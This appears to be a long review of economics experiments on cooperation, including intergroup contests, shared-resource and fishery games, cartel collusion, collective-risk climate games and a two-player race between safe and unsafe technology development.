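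Students earned an average of 333 units over ten rounds with competition and 251 without. Payments between groups cancel out, so these averages imply contributions of about 13 tokens a round with competition and 5 without. Contributions stayed nearly constant with competition, instead of declining. When groups competed, students reported 14 points more anger at free riders in their group, on a 100-point scale, and slightly more guilt about earning more than their teammates.

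The contest removed the cost of contributing, so the experiment does not show that people contribute more out of rivalry. *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* challenges the rivalry explanation more directly. In its experiments, a bonus for reaching a fixed target, with no rival to beat, raised cooperation as much as a contest did.

A large enough payment between teams can make contributing profitable for each member. *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* describes a scheme in which the team that contributes least pays the team that contributes most, in proportion to the difference. With suitable payments, each member earns the most by contributing the efficient amount, whatever the others do. In the experiment, contributions came close to that amount.

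Competition could raise total earnings in these games because contributions created wealth. In the Finnish experiment, each token a player contributed produced two. Puurtinen and Mappes caution that competition need not have this effect elsewhere, since a war can leave both sides worse off.

### When groups spend money to win

Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2007), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, studied a contest in which players spent money to improve their group's chance of winning a prize. That chance was again the group's share of total spending. Contributions produced nothing else and were not refunded.

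Suppose each member of the winning group receives a prize of V. A selfish player stops spending when another dollar would raise their expected winnings by less than a dollar. With two groups, that happens once each group has spent V/4 in total, however many members it has. Four teammates maximizing their joint earnings would count all four prizes, so they would spend four times as much. But if both groups did this, each would have the same chance of winning as before and less money.

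Groups spent much more than individuals did in the same contest, and both spent more than predicted. Late in the experiment, groups' losses were 257% of the predicted amount. When members could see one another's contributions and punish teammates, losses rose to 869%. Spending at that level was more than twice what four teammates would spend to maximize their joint earnings, so the extra spending did not serve the group.

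Punishment pushed free riders to contribute both here and in the Zurich public goods experiment, but the Zurich contributions benefited everyone in the game, while these paid for a fight. Enforcing a group's norms can therefore help or harm people overall, depending on what the group uses its contributions for.

### Do people want to help their group or hurt the rival?

In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, players cannot help their own group without hurting the other one, so their contributions do not reveal which they want to do. *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) separated the two motives by letting players choose between the original pool and a new one that gave their group the same help without affecting the other group.

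In the example with $2 tokens, either pool gives the contributor's group a net gain of $1. The harmful pool also takes $3 from the rivals, so the group ends up $4 ahead of them instead of $1. Someone who wanted to win by as much as possible would therefore choose the harmful pool, which costs no more than the harmless one.

Players contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. This suggests that people who contribute in the original game mostly want to help their teammates, and that they harm the other group because the game gives them no other way to help. In a later experiment, pairs of three-person groups played each other repeatedly, and half the pairs first went through a period of heightened conflict. Adding the harmless pool significantly reduced conflict between the groups.

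In *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups*, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018) found that people with a general concern for others favoured their own group only when this did not hurt outsiders, while more individualistic people favoured it either way.

Hostility does appear under other conditions. In *Competition Between Organizational Groups*, cues that groups were competing led people to punish members of the other group more harshly, whether or not those members had cooperated. Weisel and Böhm (2015) found that hostility also mattered when people could express it by withholding help, especially between groups that were already enemies. Halevy's result may therefore understate hostility between groups with a history of conflict, or where people can do harm by not helping.

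### Groups that share their harvest

In a commons, free riding inside groups can protect the resource. Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communication on the Partnership Solution to the Commons*, using the 12-player investment game in which talk among all the players had achieved little. They divided the players into three groups of four and had each group split its harvest equally. The experiment included 12 versions of the game, with four sessions of each and 576 students in total.

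A player who invests a token in the resource gives up the 3.25 units it would have earned elsewhere but keeps only a quarter of the harvest it brings in. Players therefore have a reason to invest less and rely on their partners' harvest, which counteracts the usual temptation to invest too much. With groups of four, the two incentives cancel out, and the predicted total investment is the optimal 156 tokens, compared with 288 when nobody shares.

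Talk within a group can undo this. If the four partners in each group agree to maximize their joint earnings, they no longer free ride on one another, and their group competes with the other two for the resource. Each group then invests 78 tokens instead of 52, for a total of 234. The table shows the average totals players actually invested.

| Who could talk | No sharing | Sharing with the same partners | Sharing with new partners each round |
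|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 284 | 150 | 153 |
| All 12 players | 263 | 165 | 169 |
| Partners only | – | 228 | 187 |
| Partners, and all 12 players | – | 211 | 181 |

The results were close to the predictions. The game's payoff function gives almost the maximum yield at a total of 150 tokens and about 79% of the maximum at 228. Even so, groups that shared and talked among themselves did much better than 12 players who did not share, whether or not the 12 could talk.

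Talk within groups reduces the number of independent competitors. If n equal competitors each maximize their own earnings in this game, they invest a total of 312n/(n + 1) tokens. That is 288 for 12 separate players, 234 for three united groups, 208 for two and 156 for one. Uniting people into groups therefore reduces overuse if they would otherwise compete as individuals, but increases it if free riding was already limiting how much they invested.

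Buckley and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage from talk within groups. Changing partners each round lowered the total from 228 to 187. When players talked in fixed groups but shared their harvest with other people, it fell to 167, because they could not coordinate with the people they shared with. If a regulator cannot keep partners from talking, it could create fewer, larger groups.

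Some fishing communities already share their catches. Japanese fishers who pool their catches bring in more for the same effort than others in the same fishery who do not. In Tonga, fishers from Lofanga, who share with changing partners, catch more for their effort than fishers from 'Uiha, who share in fixed groups. Both comparisons are consistent with the experiment's results, but neither isolates the effect of sharing, since the fishers may differ in other ways.

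### Talk within groups and talk between them

Talk between groups undid only part of the harm done by talk within them. When fixed partners could already talk to each other, adding a chat among all 12 players lowered investment from 228 to 211 tokens (p = 0.036), which removed about a quarter of the excess over the optimum. Partners who had agreed to compete hard mostly kept to that plan when they could also talk with their rivals.

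Sutter and Strassmair found a similar difference in a tournament between two teams, as described in *Shut Up and Fish* (Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues, 2009). Free riding was widespread when nobody could talk or when players could talk only to the other team, but talking within a team overcame it. The extra effort would benefit an employer, but the team members worked harder than was good for them collectively, because only one team could win.

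These results extend the 1988 finding by Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes that discussion within a subgroup increased giving to that subgroup only. But talk within a group does not always make people more aggressive towards outsiders. When Halevy and colleagues let teammates talk before choosing between the two pools, contributions to the harmless pool rose and those to the harmful one did not. Talk within groups may therefore be most dangerous when members can gain only at the other group's expense.

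### When groups can raid one another

In the sharing experiment, groups competed only by harvesting. In an experiment with 288 students in Warsaw and Vienna, groups could also attack one another. Each group of three harvested its own renewable resource, which started at 45 units, and could see the resource of a partner group. Players lost all their earnings from the game if their group's resource ran out.

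In some sessions, each round had a one-in-three chance of a random shock that destroyed between 0.5 and 1.5 units. In others, players voted after each harvest on whether to attack the partner group, and a majority in either group was enough to start a conflict. A third set of sessions combined shocks and attacks. The winner of a conflict took a third of the loser's resource, and a group's chance of winning was its share of the two groups' combined resources.

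Groups gained nothing on average by attacking. For example, a group with 30 units facing one with 20 had a 60% chance of gaining 6.7 units and a 40% chance of losing 10, so its expected gain and expected loss were both 4 units. Yet in each of the two versions that allowed attacks, all but one pair of groups fought. In about a third of cases, one group kept attacking its rival until the rival collapsed, even when there was almost nothing left to take. Groups were more likely to attack when they had more than their rivals, so scarcity does not explain the attacks.

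Shocks alone led players to harvest a significantly smaller fraction of the resource than players who faced neither shocks nor attacks. When groups could also attack, players harvested a significantly larger fraction than in either of those versions, and their resource was the most likely to run out. Players who had just harvested heavily were also more likely to vote for an attack. They may have seen raiding as insurance, a way to replace what they had used up with someone else's resource.

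Without shocks, the option to attack had no significant effect on harvesting overall, although the threat of attack could have encouraged restraint because a group that conserved its resource was more likely to win. Players harvested more after their group won a conflict and less after it lost one.

De Luca, Sekeris and Spengler, in *Can Violence Harm Cooperation?*, also found that people cooperated less on conserving a shared resource when they could pay to seize it. In theory, the threat of later punishment can sustain restraint in a repeated game, but that threat is no longer credible if users can turn to force when the resource becomes scarce. The prospect of conflict can therefore weaken restraint from the start.

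Cooperation between groups may keep a shared resource from running out but weaken cooperation within each group. Safarzynska (2017) found both effects in *Intergroup cooperation prevents resource exhaustion but undermines intra-group cooperation*.

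## Do the results hold in the field and for organisations?

Most players in these experiments were students who played for modest sums and decided only for themselves. A fisherman's catch may be his whole income, and a company's decision commits many people. Researchers have therefore compared behaviour in the games with how people use real shared resources, and have run similar games with groups and simulated firms.

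### Forests and fisheries

*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) tested whether conditional cooperation matters outside the laboratory by studying 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators, as measured in an experiment, managed their forest more successfully. The study also surveyed members about the monitoring they did at their own cost and compared this with the results of each group's forest management. Monitoring was an important way for conditional cooperators to get others to comply.

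Causation could run the other way, since people in a well-run group may learn that they can rely on their neighbours. Rustagi's later paper, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, adjusts statistically for earlier differences between groups and for how the groups formed. Forests did best where a group had both formal rules on use and cooperative values.

Results from fisheries are similar. *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience* (Fehr and Leibbrandt, 2011) studied fishermen who earned most or all of their income from fishing grounds open to everyone. Those who cooperated more in a laboratory game exploited the grounds less, as did those who were more patient. Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt (2017) found that fishermen who gave more in a public goods game were also, by their own account, more likely to denounce free riders.

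### Restraint at a trout pond

A Dutch experiment had a very different result. In *From the lab to the field*, Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2010) recruited regular customers of a commercial trout pond, mostly men over fifty, and put them in anonymous groups of four. In each of six 40-minute periods, each member could catch and keep up to two fish. For every fish a member left uncaught, the other three received €2 each. If nobody fished, each would go home with €72, enough to pay for five ordinary mornings at the pond.

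None of the men seemed to hold back. They cast their rods 0.63 times a minute on average, compared with 0.59 in control groups that received no money for uncaught fish, and they caught at least as many fish. Unlike participants in most laboratory games, they did not cooperate even at the start.

Stoop and colleagues then made the game more like a laboratory experiment. Players wrote down how many imaginary fish they would catch. They earned €1 for each fish they caught, and each fish they left earned the other three players €0.50 each. The shares in the first three rows below are calculated from average earnings.

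| Who played, and how | Share of fish left uncaught on purpose |
|---|---|
| Students, on paper in a laboratory | 16% |
| Fishermen, on paper in the pond's restaurant | 28% |
| Fishermen, on paper while fishing at the pond | 38% |
| Fishermen, with real fish | None detected |

The fishermen therefore cooperated more than students, and more still beside the water, but not when cooperating meant fishing less. A fish was probably worth less to them than the €6 it would have brought the others, so its value does not seem to explain this. When the researchers surveyed 24 customers on another day, 18 of the 20 who were willing to pay by the fish valued even their first one at less than €6. The men also failed to hold back in another version, where a smaller catch gave the group more fishing later instead of money. Noussair, van Soest and Stoop (2015), in *Cooperation in a Dynamic Fishing Game*,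 likewise found that experienced recreational fishermen depleted the stock immediately, as predicted for selfish players.

Stoop and colleagues conclude that the activity caused the difference. The men had come to fish, so restraint meant giving up something they enjoyed. Only 11 groups played the main version, and the researchers do not claim that commercial fishermen would behave the same way. The men were forbidden to talk and did not know who was in their group, whereas people who live off a fishery usually know one another.

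### Do games predict what a person does elsewhere?

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) compares several games with several kinds of conduct, whereas the fishery studies compare one game with one kind. Participants played seven one-round games, including a public goods game, and reported how often they had helped others. On another day, as they left the laboratory, each met one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone. Behaviour in the games did not explain either the help people gave or the help they reported to any significant extent.

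Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also list 26 earlier comparisons of this kind. Seven found a significant link between game and field behaviour, 14 had mixed results and five found no link. The true record is probably worse, because studies that find a link are easier to publish. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) summarizes a later meta-analysis, in which the average correlation was 0.14 and 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant. A correlation of 0.14 means that people's choices in the game account for about 2% of the variation in their behaviour outside it.

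A game better predicts behaviour in a real situation when it resembles that situation. Wang and Navarro-Martinez began with an ordinary dictator game, in which one player divides money with a passive partner. They then made the recipient someone in real need, had players earn the money, and let player and recipient meet face to face. With each change, players' choices became more closely related to whether they later gave to a charity collector in a university square. The changes did not help predict who would look up information about volunteering.

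Games did predict forest management in Ethiopia, perhaps partly because Rustagi and colleagues compared groups. A single choice is a noisy measure of a person, and some of the noise cancels out in a group average. Weak correlations between individuals also leave open whether changes that raise cooperation in a game, such as letting people talk or see one another's choices, have the same effect outside it. Stoop and colleagues cite Bandiera and colleagues, who found substantial cooperation among workers at a fruit-picking firm, but only when the workers could monitor one another.

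### Do people outside the laboratory pay to punish?

The philosopher Francesco Guala accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments but doubts that it does much to support cooperation elsewhere. He distinguishes two explanations of human cooperation. In "strong reciprocity", people accept a loss to punish free riders, even those they will never meet again. In "weak reciprocity", people cooperate because they benefit over the long run, and they deter free riders in ways that require little sacrifice. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity, weak or strong?*, argues that there is no evidence that the small egalitarian societies studied by anthropologists enforce cooperation through costly punishment. He adds that historians typically describe institutions that coordinate punishment, reduce the sacrifice it requires and give people more reason to think about the future.

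Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, replies that field evidence is hard to interpret and that concern for others probably matters outside the laboratory too. One difficulty is that people rarely need to carry out an effective threat of punishment, so an anthropologist visiting a group like those in Gächter, Renner and Sefton's 50-round game might see almost no punishment. But rare punishment could also mean that people cooperate for other reasons, so Guala's critics need some evidence that the threat exists.

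The Ethiopian results partly fit both positions. Conditional cooperators gave up time to monitor the forest. But watching for offences under a group's rules is closer to the institutions Guala describes than to a private fine that one player imposes on another.

*Punishment, Reward, and Cooperation in a Framed Field Experiment* (Noussair, van Soest and Stoop, 2011) offers more direct evidence. Participants could punish and reward one another, and they mostly punished people who did not cooperate, as players do in most laboratory experiments. But according to de Melo and Piaggio (2012), the punishment did not significantly change cooperation.

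### When people act for a group

Groups tend to compete more than individuals do when they face the same dilemma, a pattern psychologists call the discontinuity effect. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) confirmed it in *Beyond the Group Mind*, a review of 130 comparisons from games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reasons both to cooperate and to compete. They attribute the effect to groups' greater fear of the other side and greater greed.

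The gap between groups and individuals was wider when interests conflicted sharply, and when members reached a joint decision instead of each choosing alone. It was also wider when participants could communicate freely, which suggests that communication increases cooperation less between groups than between individuals. The gap was narrower when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate than when the opponent tended to cooperate regardless of what the participants did, perhaps because groups are tempted to exploit an opponent who never retaliates.

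One reason for the effect is that people who act for a group expect its members to judge them. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015) reports a test with 236 women at the University of Southampton. Each spoke to an opponent by video for a minute and then played one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Some played for themselves, and others played as members of a group of three that would share its earnings. The experimenters told half the women in each condition to expect to discuss their decision afterwards with the two other people on their side of the room.

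| Share who chose to compete | Playing for themselves | Playing for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Decision stays private | 17% | 26% |
| Expect to discuss the decision | 14% | 50% |

Expecting a discussion nearly doubled competition among group members but had no significant effect on individuals. When decisions stayed private, the difference between group members and individuals could easily be due to chance. Group members were also much more likely to think that the people on their side wanted them to compete.

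The same pressure affects leaders. Pinter, Insko and colleagues found in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* that leaders who had to answer to their group were more competitive than individuals. The Southampton researchers also cite reviews of bargaining experiments in which negotiators accountable to the people they represented made fewer concessions, used more aggressive tactics and reached fewer agreements. An executive who answers to a board and investors may feel similar pressure, though the Southampton players had only about £1 at stake.

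A commons often has more than two users, so the number of competitors also matters. Uniting people into teams can reduce overuse by leaving fewer competitors, even if each team competes hard, as in Buckley's 12-player game.

### Firms that limit output

The cartel is economists' most familiar example of organisations restraining themselves. The same mathematics describes firms that jointly limit their output and harvesters who limit their catch. In the Indiana investment game, a player who invests x tokens makes a surplus of x(18 − 0.25X) cents, where X is the group's total. The same formula gives a firm's profit when x is the number of units it makes and X is the total made by all the firms, provided that the most eager buyer would pay 18 cents more than a unit costs to produce and the price falls by a quarter of a cent with each unit sold.

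As in that game, eight competitors would make 64 units and earn 128 cents in total, while a perfect cartel would make 36 and earn 324. But a market also has customers, who gain whenever they pay less than a product is worth to them. With these numbers, the cartel would cut their total gain from 512 cents to 162. The firms' restraint earns them an extra 196 cents and costs their customers 350, which is why competition law forbids it. Experiments on cartels are still evidence about whether rivals can hold back together, but when the rivals succeed, everyone else is worse off.

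### Talk between competing firms

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, tested the effect of talk in markets of two, four, six and eight firms, with each firm run by one student. The firms chose prices instead of quantities and had no production costs. In each round, 300 simulated customers bought from the cheapest firm if its price was 100 or less, and firms that tied for cheapest split the sales.

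Players who show restraint lose more in this game than in a commons when another player doesn't. If one firm charges 99 while the others charge 100, it takes the whole market and the others earn nothing. In a single round, selfish firms should therefore undercut one another until the price is 0 or 1. In the 10-token Indiana game, by contrast, a single breach barely lowered the group's yield.

Repetition changes the prediction, because a firm that undercuts the others can lose future profits. After round 20, there was always a 5-in-6 chance of another round, so firms could expect six rounds, including the current one. A firm that keeps to an agreed price can then expect six times its share of one round's profit. If it undercuts, it gets nearly all of one round's profit and, once the others retaliate, nothing afterwards. Keeping to the price is worthwhile for a firm with at least a sixth of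 the market, so an agreement is sustainable with up to six firms but not with eight. The calculation is the same whether or not the firms can talk.

Talk still made a very large difference. The firms first played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 rounds in which they could chat for a minute before setting prices. The experiment had six markets of each size.

| Firms | Price without talk | Price with talk | Price with talk, last five rounds | Average length of an agreement to charge 100, in rounds |
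|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 90.6 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 63.0 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 58.6 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 38.7 | 3.6 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets once the firms could talk, even in those with eight firms, where in theory no agreement should last. Talk raised the price most with four firms, by about 75 points. Pairs of firms already kept prices fairly high without talking, so they had less to gain, while larger groups had more trouble keeping the price up. But the evidence that talk raises prices most with four firms is weak. The gain with four firms was larger than with two (p = 0.055), but the gains with six and eight did not differ significantly from the gain with two.

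Once an agreement broke down, the firms seldom restored it by talking. After a round with a price below 99, the chance of returning to 100 in the next round was 19% with two firms, 9% with four, 4% with six and 1% with eight. Like the Indiana groups with repeated talk, the firms could discuss the problem before every round, but a firm that raised its price alone would sell nothing.

### When the talking stops

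In six other four-firm markets, the firms talked first and then played in silence. Their average price was 89 with talk and 67 afterwards, compared with 6 in four-firm markets where the firms had not yet talked (p = 0.055). Experience alone does not explain this, because the average was only 5.7 in the second half in markets where the firms never talked.

Prices tended to fall during the silent rounds, and markets varied widely, but the result still resembles DeCaro's foraging experiment, in which groups kept up their restraint for three rounds after they lost the chat. Fonseca and Normann point out that if prices stay high after a cartel ends, competition authorities that compare prices before and after will underestimate the harm it did.

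### What firms need to say

The content of a group's discussion predicted its success poorly in the foraging games, but content matters more in cartel experiments. Andres used machine learning to analyse firms' messages and found that talk raised prices only when firms were very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave. The effect disappeared when a firm expressly distanced itself from the discussion.

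Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) studied firms that choose how much to produce, much as harvesters choose how much to take. They compared "hard" information, which others can verify, with "soft" information, which others must take on trust. Hard information raised prices only slightly, while soft information raised them substantially. Being able to discuss an agreement apparently helped the firms cooperate more than having verified facts about their rivals did.

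Penalties can work by changing what people are willing to say. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* reports an experiment in which firms were less likely to discuss price fixing openly when they risked a fine. Prices were lower when the discussion was less explicit. The fines therefore deterred cartels partly by making it harder to reach a clear agreement.

### Executives and real cartels

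The "firms" in these experiments were individual participants, and the students in Fonseca and Normann's study earned about £14 each. Real cartels involve executives and far larger sums, but their members cannot ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement, so they rely on promises and the threat of retaliation, much like players in the games.

Real cartels also occur in industries with more than a few competitors. Fonseca and Normann cite a 1970 study in which Richard Posner found that a large proportion of the cartels he examined were in industries not normally regarded as highly concentrated. In a 2006 survey of the research, Levenstein and Suslow found no simple relationship between an industry's concentration and the likelihood of collusion.

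One explanation suggested by the experiments is that two firms may keep prices high without talking, and so have no need to risk a fine by forming a cartel. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) make this argument in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*. They compared markets of two, four and six firms that chose how much to produce, and two firms found it easier to limit production without talking. Records of real cartels are also incomplete, because they cover only those that authorities caught. An industry where executives talked and failed to agree may never appear in them, so the records cannot be used to estimate how often such agreements succeed.

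## What happens when the players face a catastrophe or a race?

In the games described so far, each extra bit of overuse usually did a little more damage. But a fish stock may collapse once it falls below a critical level, and the company that comes second in a race may get almost nothing. Experimenters have built games with payoffs that model both situations.

### Paying to avert a disaster

In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced the collective-risk game. Six players start with €40 each and pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. They don't get this money back. If the account reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, everyone loses their remaining money with a known probability.

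An equal share is €20 each, or €2 a round. The earnings in the table are calculated from these rules.

| Chance of losing the savings | Groups that reached the target | Expected earnings if everyone pays €20 | Expected earnings if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

At a 10% risk, players earn more on average by ignoring the danger, so those groups did not really fail. Surprisingly, half the groups facing a 90% risk missed the target, although reaching it would have earned them five times as much as doing nothing.

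Selfishness alone does not explain this, because if five players pay their €20, even a selfish sixth player should pay too, or the group will miss the target. But if one player pays nothing, the other five do better by paying €24 each and keeping €16 than by missing the target. Players can therefore pay too little in the hope that others will make up the difference, and if too many do, the group falls short.

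Groups can do much better than Milinski's did. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, ran the game online with groups of four and a 50% risk. When players made their own decisions and could contribute any whole number of tokens from 0 to 4 in each round, 91% of groups reached the target. The smaller groups and the finer choice of contributions may both have helped. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 tokens, those who missed the target because of free riders tended to give up in a surprise second game.

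Non-binding pledges usually help as well. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the computer made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Without pledges, the three who had paid nothing, and were therefore richer, went on paying much less than the others. With pledges, they could signal that they would make up for their earlier rounds, and many more groups averted the disaster. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better outcomes when players could share their mood and expectations, but no change among committed free riders.

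### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players don't know this. The experimenters divided 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and each chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, every member lost about €15.

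The threshold was 150 chips for half the groups. For the others, a spinning wheel set it between 100 and 200 after everyone had paid. Half the groups of each kind also faced uncertainty about the size of the loss. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual amount.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Average proposal for the group | Average total pledged | Average total bought |
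|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe. In each of the two groups that failed, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. With an uncertain threshold, 16 of 20 groups made catastrophe certain, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

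The payoffs explain the collapse. If a group is exactly on course for a known threshold of 150, a player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 and loses more than €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each member, or €0.20 with the €0.05 that every chip pays each of them. A player who buys the chip therefore spends €1 to gain €0.20, although the ten members together gain €2. Uncertainty brings back the free-rider problem that the known threshold had removed.

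Barrett and Dannenberg's students kept their pledges when it paid to keep them. When the threshold was known, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, about four in five bought fewer. The Indiana players mostly kept promises that cost them money, but they had met face to face, most of them before every round. The students could exchange only numbers, and only once, so their experiment does not show that fuller discussion would also fail.

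The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of w chips, one more chip is worth €15/w + €0.05 to its buyer, which covers the €1 price only if w is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, 80% of groups avoided catastrophe when the threshold was certain, 40% when the range was 10 chips wide, and none when it was 20, 30 or 100 chips wide.

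Better information might then help a group that starts out uncertain about the threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people in groups of six, who played ten rounds and made pledges before the first and sixth. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these received an unexpected warning in round 6 that narrowed the range.

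| What players knew about the threshold | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning significantly raised payments in the second half of the game, though with ten groups per condition the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Even with this warning, only 20% of groups reached the $132 ($22 per player) that would have removed all danger. At their average payment, the chance of catastrophe was still about one in three.

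An uncertain threshold still has some deterrent effect. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

### Not knowing how much there is

People who share a resource may also be unsure how large it is. In the narrative review of 123 commons experiments, all 16 papers that tested this kind of uncertainty found it raised harvests. Many of them compared a pool of known size with one that might hold, for example, anything from 100 to 900 units. As the range widened, players took more, overestimated what was there and expected others to take more. Amnon Rapoport co-wrote nine of the 16 papers, so the results are not fully independent, but the other seven also found larger harvests.

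Other kinds of uncertainty can make people more careful. In both papers where players didn't know how many people were playing, they took less. A risk of sudden loss encouraged restraint in three of five papers, but sometimes not enough. In 1992, Walker and Gardner changed the investment game so that heavy use could destroy the resource for good, while use below a certain level was safe. Most groups failed to stay below that level and lost the resource.

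### A race with a prize

In the collective-risk game, the players either all escape the disaster or all suffer it. A race also has a winner, which gives each player a reason to take risks that the others avoid. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied this in a two-player game in which each player ran a company racing for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

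In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. They also earned 1 unit each that round if both chose Safe, or 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

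A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback. Tied players each faced their own risk, and the loser faced none.

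If neither player ever changes their choice, two Safe players earn 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each over nine rounds. A lone Unsafe player earns 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6, while the Safe rival earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Two Unsafe players tie and earn 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 each. The Unsafe payoffs don't yet include the risk of a setback, so expected earnings are those payoffs multiplied by the chance of avoiding one.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
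|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, there is no dilemma, because Unsafe is the best reply to either choice and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. Safe becomes the best reply to Safe once the maximum risk exceeds 51.5%, where the expected payoff from Unsafe, 121.6 × (1 − risk), falls to the 59 that Safe earns. Unsafe remains the best reply to Unsafe up to 92.1%, where its expected payoff, 68 × (1 − risk), falls to the 5.4 that Safe earns. At 60% and 90%, each player therefore does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria, one in which both play Safe and one in which both play Unsafe.

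The upper limit depends on how the setback rule treats ties. At one point in their supplement, Fernández Domingos and Han apply a tied player's risk only to the 50-unit prize, but in their payoff formulas and the players' instructions they apply it to all earnings. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up with language models, also describes a setback as wiping out everything. If only the prize were at risk, two Unsafe players would still earn 23 each at 90% risk, and Unsafe would always be the best reply to Unsafe.

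Players who can change their choice between rounds need to choose Unsafe only once to finish half a step ahead of a rival who always chooses Safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds adds only a 10% chance of a setback, and it raises the expected payoff from about 59 to about 99. A player who always chooses Safe is therefore easy to exploit at every level of risk in the experiment.

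A player can also earn more by coming second. At 90%, a player who chooses Safe once and then Unsafe eight times against a rival who always chooses Unsafe finishes just behind and earns 16.6 with no risk of a setback. The winner's expected earnings are 11.8.

### How people played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions: that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%.

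Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% version, which the researchers added later. The difference from each of the other versions is barely significant (p = 0.049). The samples also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the players in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one of their models, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But some pairs may have been more reckless throughout, which would produce the same pattern. When the researchers allowed each pair its own baseline, as they had planned in advance, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in the comparable model without baselines and no longer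 clearly significant (p = 0.057).

Matching a rival's choice isn't necessarily reciprocity either, because a selfish player who had worked out the best replies at 60% or 90% would match it just as a conditional cooperator would.

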